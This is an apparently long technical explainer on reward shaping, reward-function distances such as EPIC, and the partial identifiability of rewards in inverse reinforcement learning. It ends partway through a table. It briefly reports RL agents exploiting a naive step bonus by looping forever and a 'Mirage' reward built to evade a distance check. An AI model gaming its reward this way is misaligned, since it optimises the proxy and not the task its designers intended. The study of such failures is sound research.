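*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent goes to the first goal, even though its original reward is 0. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

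In an endless task, the agent would lose the 1000 again on leaving the goal, but here it never leaves. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem, since the shaped rewards are then 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last bonus to zero instead, but the same problem then arises in the states just before the goals. Bahrpeyma adds that a program that learns its potential must explicitly set it to zero in final states, because learning may not produce that value.

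Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. Suppose an agent gets 5 for leaving a room, which ends the task, and 0 for each step it stays. Leaving at once is best. If every reward increases by 1 and γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 6 but staying forever is worth 10. In an endless task, this change is potential shaping with the same nonzero potential in every state, so it preserves the best policy. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the final state's potential must be zero.

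### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the shaping proofs to multiple agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria even if each agent has its own potential. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, an agent faces an ordinary decision process, and its potential shifts the return of all its policies by the same amount, so the difference in return between any two policies stays the same. Lu and colleagues also proved that for any other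 form of bonus, the equilibria change under some combination of dynamics and rewards.

A game can have many equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach because it changes how they explore. They may settle on a better or worse equilibrium than they would have without shaping. In earlier experiments that Devlin and Kudenko cite, shaping made better equilibria more likely.

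The rule about final states also applies to games with several agents. Grześ considers a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. If the game ends after those actions and the state reached by a mismatch has a large enough potential, failing to match becomes an equilibrium.

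### The same best policy, but different learning

Less is known in theory about how much shaping helps, and Bahrpeyma's review finds only partial results. Laud and DeJong, for example, measured the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They showed that when shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than of the whole task.

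Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how different potentials affect the same agent in two navigation tasks on a 9-by-9 grid. In one, a wall with a single gap separates the start from the goal. In the other, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has 324 steps to reach the goal. It has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 window. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm for training neural-network policies.

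Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared training without a bonus to training with a bonus based on one of two potentials. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and were zero at final states. As a control, they tried a naive bonus that rewarded every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal and never penalised a step that increased it. They registered their main comparisons in advance and trained ten agents for three million steps in each condition. The table gives the average success rate over all of training.

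| Bonus | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The naive bonus stopped all 20 agents from learning. They moved in loops, like the bicycle in the 1998 experiment. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever earns about 2 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

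On the lava task, agents without a bonus mostly failed because they didn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap and helped with both views, although its advantage over no bonus was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499, compared with 0.007 for the narrower one). The straight-line potential often points into the lava and did not help. On the wall task with the narrower view, it made learning significantly slower than no bonus. So a bonus that provably preserves the optimal policy can still make an agent perform worse throughout training.

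The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths. During the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53% of training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without a bonus. An agent halfway to the goal has a potential of about −0.5, and final states have a potential of zero, so stepping into lava brings an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because the discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an agent that has only begun to learn responds to the immediate bonus.

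On the wall task with the narrower view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, and this remains unexplained. Because the potential is negative and γ is below 1, standing still earns a small bonus at every step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the bonus caused the failures by raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at final states, which turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still failed. Another possible cause is that the agent's value estimates have to account for a potential computed from the whole map, while the agent sees only a small window of it.

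The experiments used two small tasks, one algorithm and one set of training settings, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which raising or lowering a potential by a constant improved learning with neural networks, even though such a shift is irrelevant in theory.

### Potentials and bonuses from language models

Designers can now use a language or vision model to generate the guidance they used to write by hand. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review describes two ways to do this, and the shaping theorem guarantees the same optimal behaviour for only one of them.

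The safe way to shape rewards with a model is to have it supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), for instance, use a model that handles both images and text to update a potential from preferences between paths. If a model rates how promising each state is and the designer uses the rating as Φ, even absurd ratings leave the best policy unchanged, provided, as usual, that final states have a rating of zero and the bonus includes the discount factor. If the rating of the same state varies between queries, the program must also store the rating from the agent's arrival and reuse it on departure, or the terms will not cancel.

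The other way is to have a language model write the reward as code and revise it after seeing the results of training. Often this code replaces the original reward, so there is no separate task reward whose optimal policy shaping could preserve. If the designer instead adds the code's output to the original reward, the optimal policy is guaranteed to be preserved only if that output has potential form. A bonus of "3 points for every step towards the goal" looks sensible but repeats the mistake in Klassen's four-position example. The two-step path test by Jenner and colleagues can detect this mistake in a small environment.

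A bonus that fails the test may still be repairable. Bahrpeyma describes methods by Forbes and colleagues for novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and usually lack potential form. One method subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing overall by collecting it. Forbes and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires long exploration, training with earlier corrections of this kind did no better than training without a bonus. A 2025 method that adjusts the bonus using the agent's own value estimates kept the benefit of the novelty bonus in that game. However, it preserves the best policy only if training converges to a stable policy.

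## 2020: measuring the distance between two rewards with EPIC

The theory of shaping establishes when two rewards are equivalent, but a learned reward is almost never equivalent to the true one, so engineers need to know how far apart the two are. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believed was the first way to quantify the difference between rewards without training a policy.

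They also wanted the comparison to hold in environments where nobody has used the reward yet. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) gives the example of a team that learns a reward in simulation and then uses it to train a policy further in the real world.

In the two-room world, the reward that copies R but subtracts 2 points for each step from room 1 to room 0 has the same best policy as R. Suppose the environment changes so that both actions in room 1 lead to room 0. The agent can then only choose whether to keep returning to room 1. Under R, always returning is worth 5.26 and never moving is worth 0. Under the modified reward, always returning is worth −4.21, so an agent that optimizes it never moves, and its regret under R is 5.26.

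Gleave and colleagues make the same point with two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a grid of 3 by 3 squares. Under both, the best route runs along the middle row as long as every move succeeds. Path subtracts 1 point for stepping onto the top or bottom row, while Cliff subtracts 1 point for the top row and 4 for the bottom. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row, despite losing 1 point, to stay away from the bottom row. Watching trained policies on a grid without slipping would suggest that the two rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

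EPIC gives two rewards a distance of zero if positive scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. It is designed to count every other difference, since any of them could matter in some environment. To compute the distance, it first removes the effect of shaping and then the effect of scale.

### A canonical form for rewards

EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form by adding shaping, chosen so that rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. It therefore doesn't need to identify which part of the original reward is shaping, which nobody can tell from the reward's values.

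The calculation needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, which the user chooses. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that leaves state s, with the action and the next state picked at random from these distributions. The dynamics play no part in this average. Let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states, again using the chosen distribution. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

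Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. Shaping subtracts Φ(s), which the term −m(s) puts back, and adds γΦ(s'), which γm(s') removes. These two terms also introduce multiples of Φ̄, but the last term, −γm̄, cancels them, so shaping leaves the canonical form unchanged.

The last term also removes any constant added to every reward. In their slides on EPIC, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical form more simply as the shaped version of R in which the average reward for leaving any state is zero. With γ below 1, only one version has this property. Because the added terms are a form of potential shaping, the canonical form still orders policies exactly as R does.

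In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, suppose both states and both actions are equally likely. Under R, which gives 1 for each step that ends in room 1, the average reward for a step from either room is 0.5. The canonical form is then R + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, or R − 0.5. Under the shaped reward with potentials of 0 and 10, the average is 5 for steps that start in room 0, −5 for steps that start in room 1, and 0 overall. The canonical reward for the step from room 0 to room 1 is then 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, the same as under R.

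| Step | R | Shaped R | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

The invariance holds for any choice of the two distributions, but Gleave and colleagues recommend broad ones. A faulty reward value shifts the averages in proportion to the probability of its step, so spreading the probability widely limits the error from any one value.

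Because EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, its averages include steps that can never happen, and a learned reward may have had no training data on those steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* addressed this problem in 2022.

### From correlation to distance

The second stage compares the two canonical forms on a coverage distribution, which is a distribution of steps that the user also chooses. It uses the Pearson correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Multiplying either quantity by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged. The Pearson distance is

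D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The square root makes D equal to half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which 1 − ρ alone does not.

The next table gives the distance between R and four other rewards in the two-room world, with all combinations of room, action and next room equally likely. The middle column shows the Pearson distance between the rewards without first converting them to canonical form.

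| Reward compared with R | Pearson distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| R with shaping (potentials 0 and 10) | 0.38 | 0 |
| R with a charge of 0.5 for leaving room 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| R with a charge of 2 for leaving room 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| −R | 1 | 1 |

Without the canonical form, R and its shaped version have a correlation of 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. The shaped version is equivalent to R, yet it would look further from R than the reward with the 2-point charge, which can cause a regret of 5.26 when the environment changes. EPIC correctly puts the shaped version closer. It also puts the reward with the half-point charge closer to R than the one with the 2-point charge. The half-point charge causes no regret in the changed environment, because returning to room 1 is still worth 2.89 and never moving is worth 0.

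### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for one reward, R_B, and its user judges it by another, R_A. With finitely many states and actions, the regret is at most

16K‖R_A‖(1 − γ)⁻¹D,

where D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards and ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of R_A on the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two best policies do. It must be large enough that, at every time, neither policy takes any step with more than K times the probability of that step under the coverage distribution. If a policy is certain to take a step that makes up one in a thousand of the compared steps, K is at least 1,000. If the compared steps leave it out altogether, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

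The proof starts by scaling both canonical forms to the same size. The average absolute difference between them on the coverage distribution is then at most 2D. The policies can take a step up to K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution, so the average difference at each time is at most 2KD. Summing the discounted differences shows that either policy's return differs between the two rewards by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Choosing the wrong policy therefore loses at most twice that much return, or 4KD/(1 − γ). Undoing the scaling multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical form, which is at most 4‖R_A‖, so the constant becomes 16.

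The bound can be very loose. With uniform coverage of the eight combinations in the two-room world, K is 8, because the best policy is certain to take a step to which uniform coverage gives a probability of 1/8. The size of R is √0.5, so the bound is 16 × 8 × √0.5 × 10 × D, or about 905D. For the 2-point charge this gives 326. Regret in this world cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.011. The theorem is mainly useful for guaranteeing that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in any environment where K stays finite.

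The 2022 dissertation adds a condition that the 2020 statement of the theorem left out. The coverage distribution must come from picking the state, action and next state independently from the distributions used for the canonical form. The proof requires the canonical form to average zero over the compared steps, which is guaranteed only under this condition. The condition conflicts with the practical advice to lower K by leaving out impossible steps. Gleave acknowledges that a narrower coverage distribution is often preferable in practice, even though the theorem then no longer applies.

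For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues must also assume that the rewards do not change too abruptly between neighbouring steps. Without this assumption, two rewards could differ enormously on the exact path of the best policy, which random sampling would have no chance of landing on.

A large EPIC distance does not imply large regret. Suppose the next state is random and doesn't depend on the agent's action, and the reward depends only on the states. Every policy then has the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are. No distance between rewards can therefore guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. Skalse and colleagues later obtained a lower bound on worst-case regret with distances designed for one fixed environment.

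### Two simpler distances and the cost of computing them

Gleave and colleagues had no established methods to test EPIC against, so they devised two. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) samples whole paths, calculates their returns under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. Earlier researchers had plotted such returns against each other and judged the match by eye.

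ERC works if every path starts in the same state and either never ends or always ends in the same state, because shaping then changes all returns by the same amount. It can fail with several starting states. An example in the two-room world uses two paths from each room, one that spends every later moment in room 1 and one that spends it in room 0. Under R, the returns are 10 and 0 from either room. Under the shaped reward, they are 10 and 0 from room 0, but 0 and −10 from room 1. The ERC distance between these equivalent rewards is 0.38. Larger potentials can push the distance close to 0 or 1 for almost any pair of rewards.

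The other method, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), looks for the scaling and shaping of R_A that bring it as close as possible to R_B. It then divides the remaining difference by the difference that would remain if R_A were zero everywhere, so that R_B's scale doesn't affect the result. NPEC correctly ignores shaping, but the distance from R_A to R_B may differ from the distance from R_B to R_A. In large environments, it also has to search for the best potential by training a neural network, which may not find it.

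In a test called PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. The sparse reward gives 1 point close to the origin, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. Gleave and colleagues tested each reward with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. Sparse and dense rewards with the same penalty setting are equivalent, and EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between them. For one of these pairs, NPEC gave 0.58 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, and ERC gave 0.56. ERC gave a smaller distance, 0.41, between the sparse rewards with and without the penalty, although those two are not equivalent.

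ERC did better in tests with two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the rewards all had similar shaping. In Hopper, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for no correlation, to every pair of a running reward and a backflip reward, while ERC gave lower distances to the pairs that rewarded movement in the same direction.

To estimate EPIC in an environment too large to list in full, a program samples steps from the coverage distribution, and state-action pairs to estimate the averages in the canonical form. The next table gives the resources needed for 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards. The last row gives the resources needed to train three policies on each reward instead.

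| Method | Time | Steps in the environment | Reward evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small sample | 17 seconds | 8,192 | 17 million |
| EPIC, full sample | 1 hour 52 minutes | 65,536 | 1.07 billion |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 6.6 million | 6.6 million |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 75 million | 75 million |
| Policy training | 4 hours 6 minutes | 75 million | 75 million |

The small sample was accurate enough for most purposes, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. EPIC needs very few steps in the environment, which is useful if each step requires moving a real robot. But it evaluates the reward for every combination of a sampled step and a sampled state-action pair, so it loses some of its advantage when the reward model is a large, slow network.

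### Learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models in four ways. One model learned directly from the true reward's values and another from comparisons between short stretches of path. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward alongside a policy that imitates an expert. One took only states as input, and the other took states and actions. A fifth reward, Mirage, was written by hand to make the distances misleading.

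The researchers measured each reward's EPIC distance to the true reward with three coverage distributions: one with steps from a random policy, one with steps from an expert policy, and one with steps from a mixture that had a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They then trained nine new policies on each reward and measured their average true return in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

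| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
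| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The learned rewards with small distances produced good policies, and those with large distances produced bad ones. This held for all four learned rewards, even in the test maze, although the distances were computed in the original maze and a policy trained there runs into the moved wall. Distance and regret also tracked each other closely while the reward models were training. The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the coverage distributions did not meet its conditions.

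The experiment includes too few rewards to show whether EPIC can rank models of similar quality. It shows only that EPIC can separate good models from bad ones. In the test maze, the reward model trained on comparisons produced better policies than the true reward did, so differences of a point or two in return may be due more to policy training than to the reward.

The two adversarial rewards illustrate the false positives that EPIC was meant to catch. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Anyone who judged the rewards by these policies would have approved both. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly, which was consistent with the rewards' large EPIC distances.

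The choice of coverage distribution affected EPIC less than it affected NPEC or ERC. With EPIC, the states-only adversarial reward was 8 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based one under random coverage, and 5 times as far under expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 96 to 2 with NPEC and from 22 to 1.5 with ERC.

### Mirage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives more reward than it does at the goal. The spot is on the other side of the wall from the agent's starting position. A random policy rarely gets there, and the expert has no reason to go there.

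Under random coverage, Mirage's distance to the true reward is 0.017, less than half that of the best learned model (0.036), yet policies trained on Mirage score −30.4, compared with −5.47 for policies trained on that model. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, but even its upper end is below the distance of every learned model. Under expert coverage, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward by EPIC distance. NPEC and ERC also gave Mirage very small distances under at least one of these two distributions.

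With mixed coverage, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397, about the same as for the states-only adversarial reward. It rises because the expert takes the agent around the wall and the random policy then takes it off the direct route, so some sampled steps pass near the false goal.

The regret bound helps explain the failure. EPIC averages over the sampled steps, so a large difference in a rarely sampled place adds little to the distance, but a policy trained on Mirage spends most of its time there. The bound accounts for this through K, which would be so large that a distance of 0.017 would guarantee almost nothing. But calculating K requires knowing where the best policies go, and EPIC was supposed to make finding those policies unnecessary.

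Gleave and colleagues argue that any test that treats a reward as a black box, including policy training, can only detect problems on the steps it covers. The PointMaze experiment nevertheless points to an advantage of policy training. Training optimizes for high reward, so it tends to lead the agent to places where a reward model assigns too much reward. It exposed the flaw in Mirage, while sampling steps from a random policy did not.

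The mixed-coverage remedy also required an expert policy, which Gleave and colleagues had trained on the true reward. Someone with only a learned reward may have no such policy. A different mirage could also go undetected, even with the mixture, if it were placed where neither the expert nor the random policy takes the agent.

They generally advise covering all plausible steps broadly without wasting samples on impossible ones. The slides add a rule of thumb that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar and broad coverage makes them look too different. Mirage fits this rule, but in another of their tests narrow coverage made a good reward look too different. They confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal and sampled steps only from there. Mirage again looked identical to the true reward, but the distance of the model learned from reward values rose from 0.036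 to 0.705, farther than one of the adversarial rewards. This may be because the true reward barely varies within such a small area, so the model's small errors dominate the correlation.

### Comparing rewards when the true one is unknown

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, used it to generate synthetic training data, and compared the learned rewards with it. Gleave expects models trained on real human data to be further from the true reward, and notes that the ranking of the learning methods could change, since some may handle imperfect feedback better.

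If the true reward exists but is impractical to query often, the triangle inequality lets a benchmark's designers compare learned rewards with a substitute instead. They could query the true reward enough times to build a substitute that they know to be within, say, 0.05 of it. Any learned reward within 0.10 of the substitute is then within 0.15 of the true reward, with no further queries needed. For tasks where the reward exists only in people's judgements, Gleave and colleagues suggest training the substitute on a large set of human data, but then nobody can measure how far the substitute is from the true reward.

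For tasks with no substitute, "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" proposes training several reward models with different methods or data and grouping them by EPIC distance. It argues that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods have arrived at a similar result. It also suggests examining one member of a cluster in detail to see what it rewards, then using the regret bound to extend some of the conclusions to the other members.

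The argument assumes that the models' errors are largely independent. If the models were trained on data with the same gap, or if the people who supplied the data share a bias, the models may agree because they are wrong in the same way. The largest cluster could then be the models with the most common error.

Clustering also depends on coverage, like any other use of EPIC. In PointMaze, under random coverage, the distances to the true reward and the triangle inequality imply that Mirage and the two good learned models lie within about 0.11 of one another. An engineer who didn't know the true reward would probably put all three in one cluster. Inspecting either of the good models would not reveal Mirage's false goal, and choosing Mirage as the cluster's representative would produce policies that score around −30. In the dissertation, Gleave sees only limited use for EPIC without a true reward,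 because it can compare and perhaps cluster learned models but cannot show whether any of them is correct.

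## 2022: the full list of reward changes that leave behaviour the same

The 1999 theorem covers bonuses that are safe in every environment. Many more changes are safe in one fixed environment, and researchers needed the full list for inverse reinforcement learning, where the data usually come from one expert in one environment. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and acknowledged then that an expert's behaviour does not single out one reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Ng and Russell described the rewards that fit an optimal expert when the reward depends only on the state. In 2021, Cao and colleagues studied experts who act partly at random, with rewards that could also depend on the action.

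The experts in the 2021 work are entropy-maximising, meaning they seek reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, where R gives 1 for each step that ends in room 1, an expert whose bonus has a weight of 1 chooses room 1 on 73% of its steps, whichever room it is in. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) constructs a reward that fits such behaviour perfectly by taking the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action. Here, that reward is log 0.73 = −0.31 for steps that end in room 1 and log 0.27 = −1.31 for steps that end in room 0.

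In this world the recipe gives R minus a constant, but in general it gives a shaped version of the expert's reward that may look nothing like the original. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan, because the expert's most likely action always has the highest immediate reward. To pick out a single reward, the engineer has to add an assumption, such as that doing nothing always earns 0. The engineer can't confirm this assumption from the behaviour, because some reward fits the behaviour whatever value the engineer assigns to doing nothing. But comparing policies in the same environment doesn't require the assumption, because the same study proves that all the shaped versions give the same difference in value between any two policies.

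### Sorting rewards into classes

Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, turned this observation into a general method. The method groups reward functions in two ways. The first puts two rewards in the same class if a given source of data about the true reward would produce the same data for both, even in unlimited amounts, so no algorithm can distinguish them using that source. The second puts two rewards in the same class if they lead to the same result in the intended use, such as training an optimal policy.

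The source suffices for the use if its classes are at least as fine as the use's, meaning that any two rewards in the same class under the source are also in the same class under the use. Similarly, knowing someone's street is enough to know their town if no street crosses a town boundary.

The method also ranks data sources. One source gives strictly more information about the reward than another if its classes subdivide the other's. Processing the data cannot reduce this ambiguity, because if two rewards produce the same data, anything computed from that data is also the same for both. An engineer who finds the action values Q too ambiguous for some purpose can therefore also rule out, as a data source, any expert policy derived from Q.

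### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and colleagues describe each class by the changes that keep a reward inside it. One of these changes, which they introduced, is S'-redistribution. It is any change that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state:

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')],

where the average is over the next state s' under the given dynamics.

Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks, so an attempt to move from room 0 to room 1 succeeds with probability 0.8. R gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, an average of 0.8 per attempt. Another reward gives −1 for success and 8 for failure, which also averages 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. Although this reward is higher for failure, the agent can't choose to fail, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards.

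S'-redistribution also permits any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. Such changes are the only ones it permits in the original two-room world, where actions always succeed and so each has only one outcome. They account for the four dimensions of harmless change that potential shaping leaves out.

Action values determine a reward up to S'-redistribution and no further. The Bellman equation for a policy π, rearranged, says that

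E[R(s, a, s')] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s', a')],

where π chooses a'. So Q fixes the expected reward of each action, and the expected rewards fix Q.

The studies from 2000 and 2021 could not have revealed this kind of ambiguity, because their rewards did not depend on the next state and S'-redistribution leaves such rewards unchanged. EPIC, which ignores the dynamics, treats rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution as different, while later distances such as STARC treat them as equivalent.

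### Rewards with the same order of policies

Skalse and colleagues had left open the question of which rewards order all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2022) answered it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a fixed environment, two rewards order policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

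The proof replaces each reward function with a list of expected rewards, one for each state-action pair. For the two rooms, the list has four numbers. Two rewards have the same list exactly when they differ by S'-redistribution. A policy's expected return is the inner product of this list and the policy's occupancy measure, which here also has one entry per pair.

The next step is to count the changes to the list that leave every policy's return exactly as it was. Potential shaping does this when the potential averages zero over the starting states. In the two rooms, where the agent starts in room 0, this means Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) can take any value, so these changes form one dimension. To see whether there are others, Skalse and Abate look at how much occupancy measures can vary. In the two rooms they vary in two independent directions, and since their entries always add up to 10, they span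 three dimensions of the four-dimensional space of lists. A change that affects no return must be at right angles to all three, which leaves one dimension, and the shaping already accounts for it. The same argument works for any number of states and actions.

For two rewards to rank policies in the same order, their expected returns only have to satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0, rather than be equal. Scaling the reward gives the factor a, and shaping with a constant potential adds the constant b. None of these changes depends on where the agent starts, so if two rewards rank policies in the same order for one distribution over starting states, they do so for every such distribution, provided that every state remains reachable.

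### Rewards with the same best policies

If only the best policies have to stay the same, the reward can change much more. Skalse and colleagues call the permitted changes optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

in every state and for every action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁.

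To construct a reward with the same optimal actions, we give each state s any new value Ψ(s). For each action that was originally optimal, we then set the reward so that the reward plus the discounted new value of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s), by any amount.

Two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R₁, so Ψ(s) equals the maximum of the left-hand side over actions. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal values under R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function of R₂. Ψ must therefore be that function, and the actions that reach equality are optimal under R₂ as well as R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal policies, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the conditions on Ψ.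 The theorem nearly restates the definition of "optimal", but it shows how to construct every reward with a given set of optimal policies.

In the two rooms, moving to room 1 and staying there are the best actions under R. If we set the new values to Ψ(0) = 0 and Ψ(1) = −10, moving to room 1 must earn 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and staying there must earn −10 + 9 = −1. Staying in room 0 must earn less than 0, and leaving room 1 must earn less than −10, so we can use −3 and −30. The resulting reward is negative for both actions in room 1, but the best policy is still to go there and stay.

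A much smaller change is enough to alter the order of policies. If R stays the same except that leaving room 1 gives a reward of −5, the condition holds with Ψ equal to 10 in both rooms, since leaving is worth −5 + 9 = 4, which is below 10. Going to room 1 and staying is still best, but the value of alternating between the rooms drops from 5.26 to 5.26 − 5 × 4.74 = −18.4, far below the 0 for never moving.

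The difference between the two theorems is easiest to see by comparing how much return each mistake loses. An action's shortfall is how far its optimal action value falls below that of the best action in the same state. Shaping the reward with the optimal value function as the potential makes every action's expected reward equal to minus its shortfall. Since shaping shifts all returns equally, a policy's expected return is the best possible return minus the discounted shortfalls of the actions it takes. The table shows the shortfalls of the two mistakes the agent can make, followed by the returns of three policies.

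| Reward | Shortfall of staying in room 0 | Shortfall of leaving room 1 | Go and stay | Alternate | Never move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.26 | 0 |
| R with shaping (potentials 0 and 10) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.26 | 0 |
| R with −0.5 for leaving room 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 2.89 | 0 |
| R with −5 for leaving room 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | −18.4 | 0 |
| Reward built from Ψ(0) = 0, Ψ(1) = −10 | 3 | 20 | 0 | −94.7 | −30 |

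All five rewards have the same best policies because the same actions have a shortfall of zero under each. Only the first two rank all policies in the same order, because that requires their shortfalls to be in the same proportion. The reward with −0.5 keeps the three policies in the table in order, but its shortfalls are in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so it ranks the dawdling policy above the alternating one.

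### What each kind of data leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly uses three models of the expert. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the optimal action value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. An entropy-maximising expert also takes into account that its future actions will be partly random. Skalse and Abate compare it to a traveller who takes a slow direct train because the faster route has connections that are easy to miss.

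Comparisons can be between whole paths or fragments, which are finite stretches of a path. In noiseless comparisons, people always prefer the option with the higher return. In noisy comparisons, they make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, where a higher β again means fewer mistakes. The next table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data from one environment, with β known and every state reachable. The last two columns show whether the data are enough to find the best policies and to rank all policies in that environment.

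| Data | What the data leave undetermined | Best policies | Order of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
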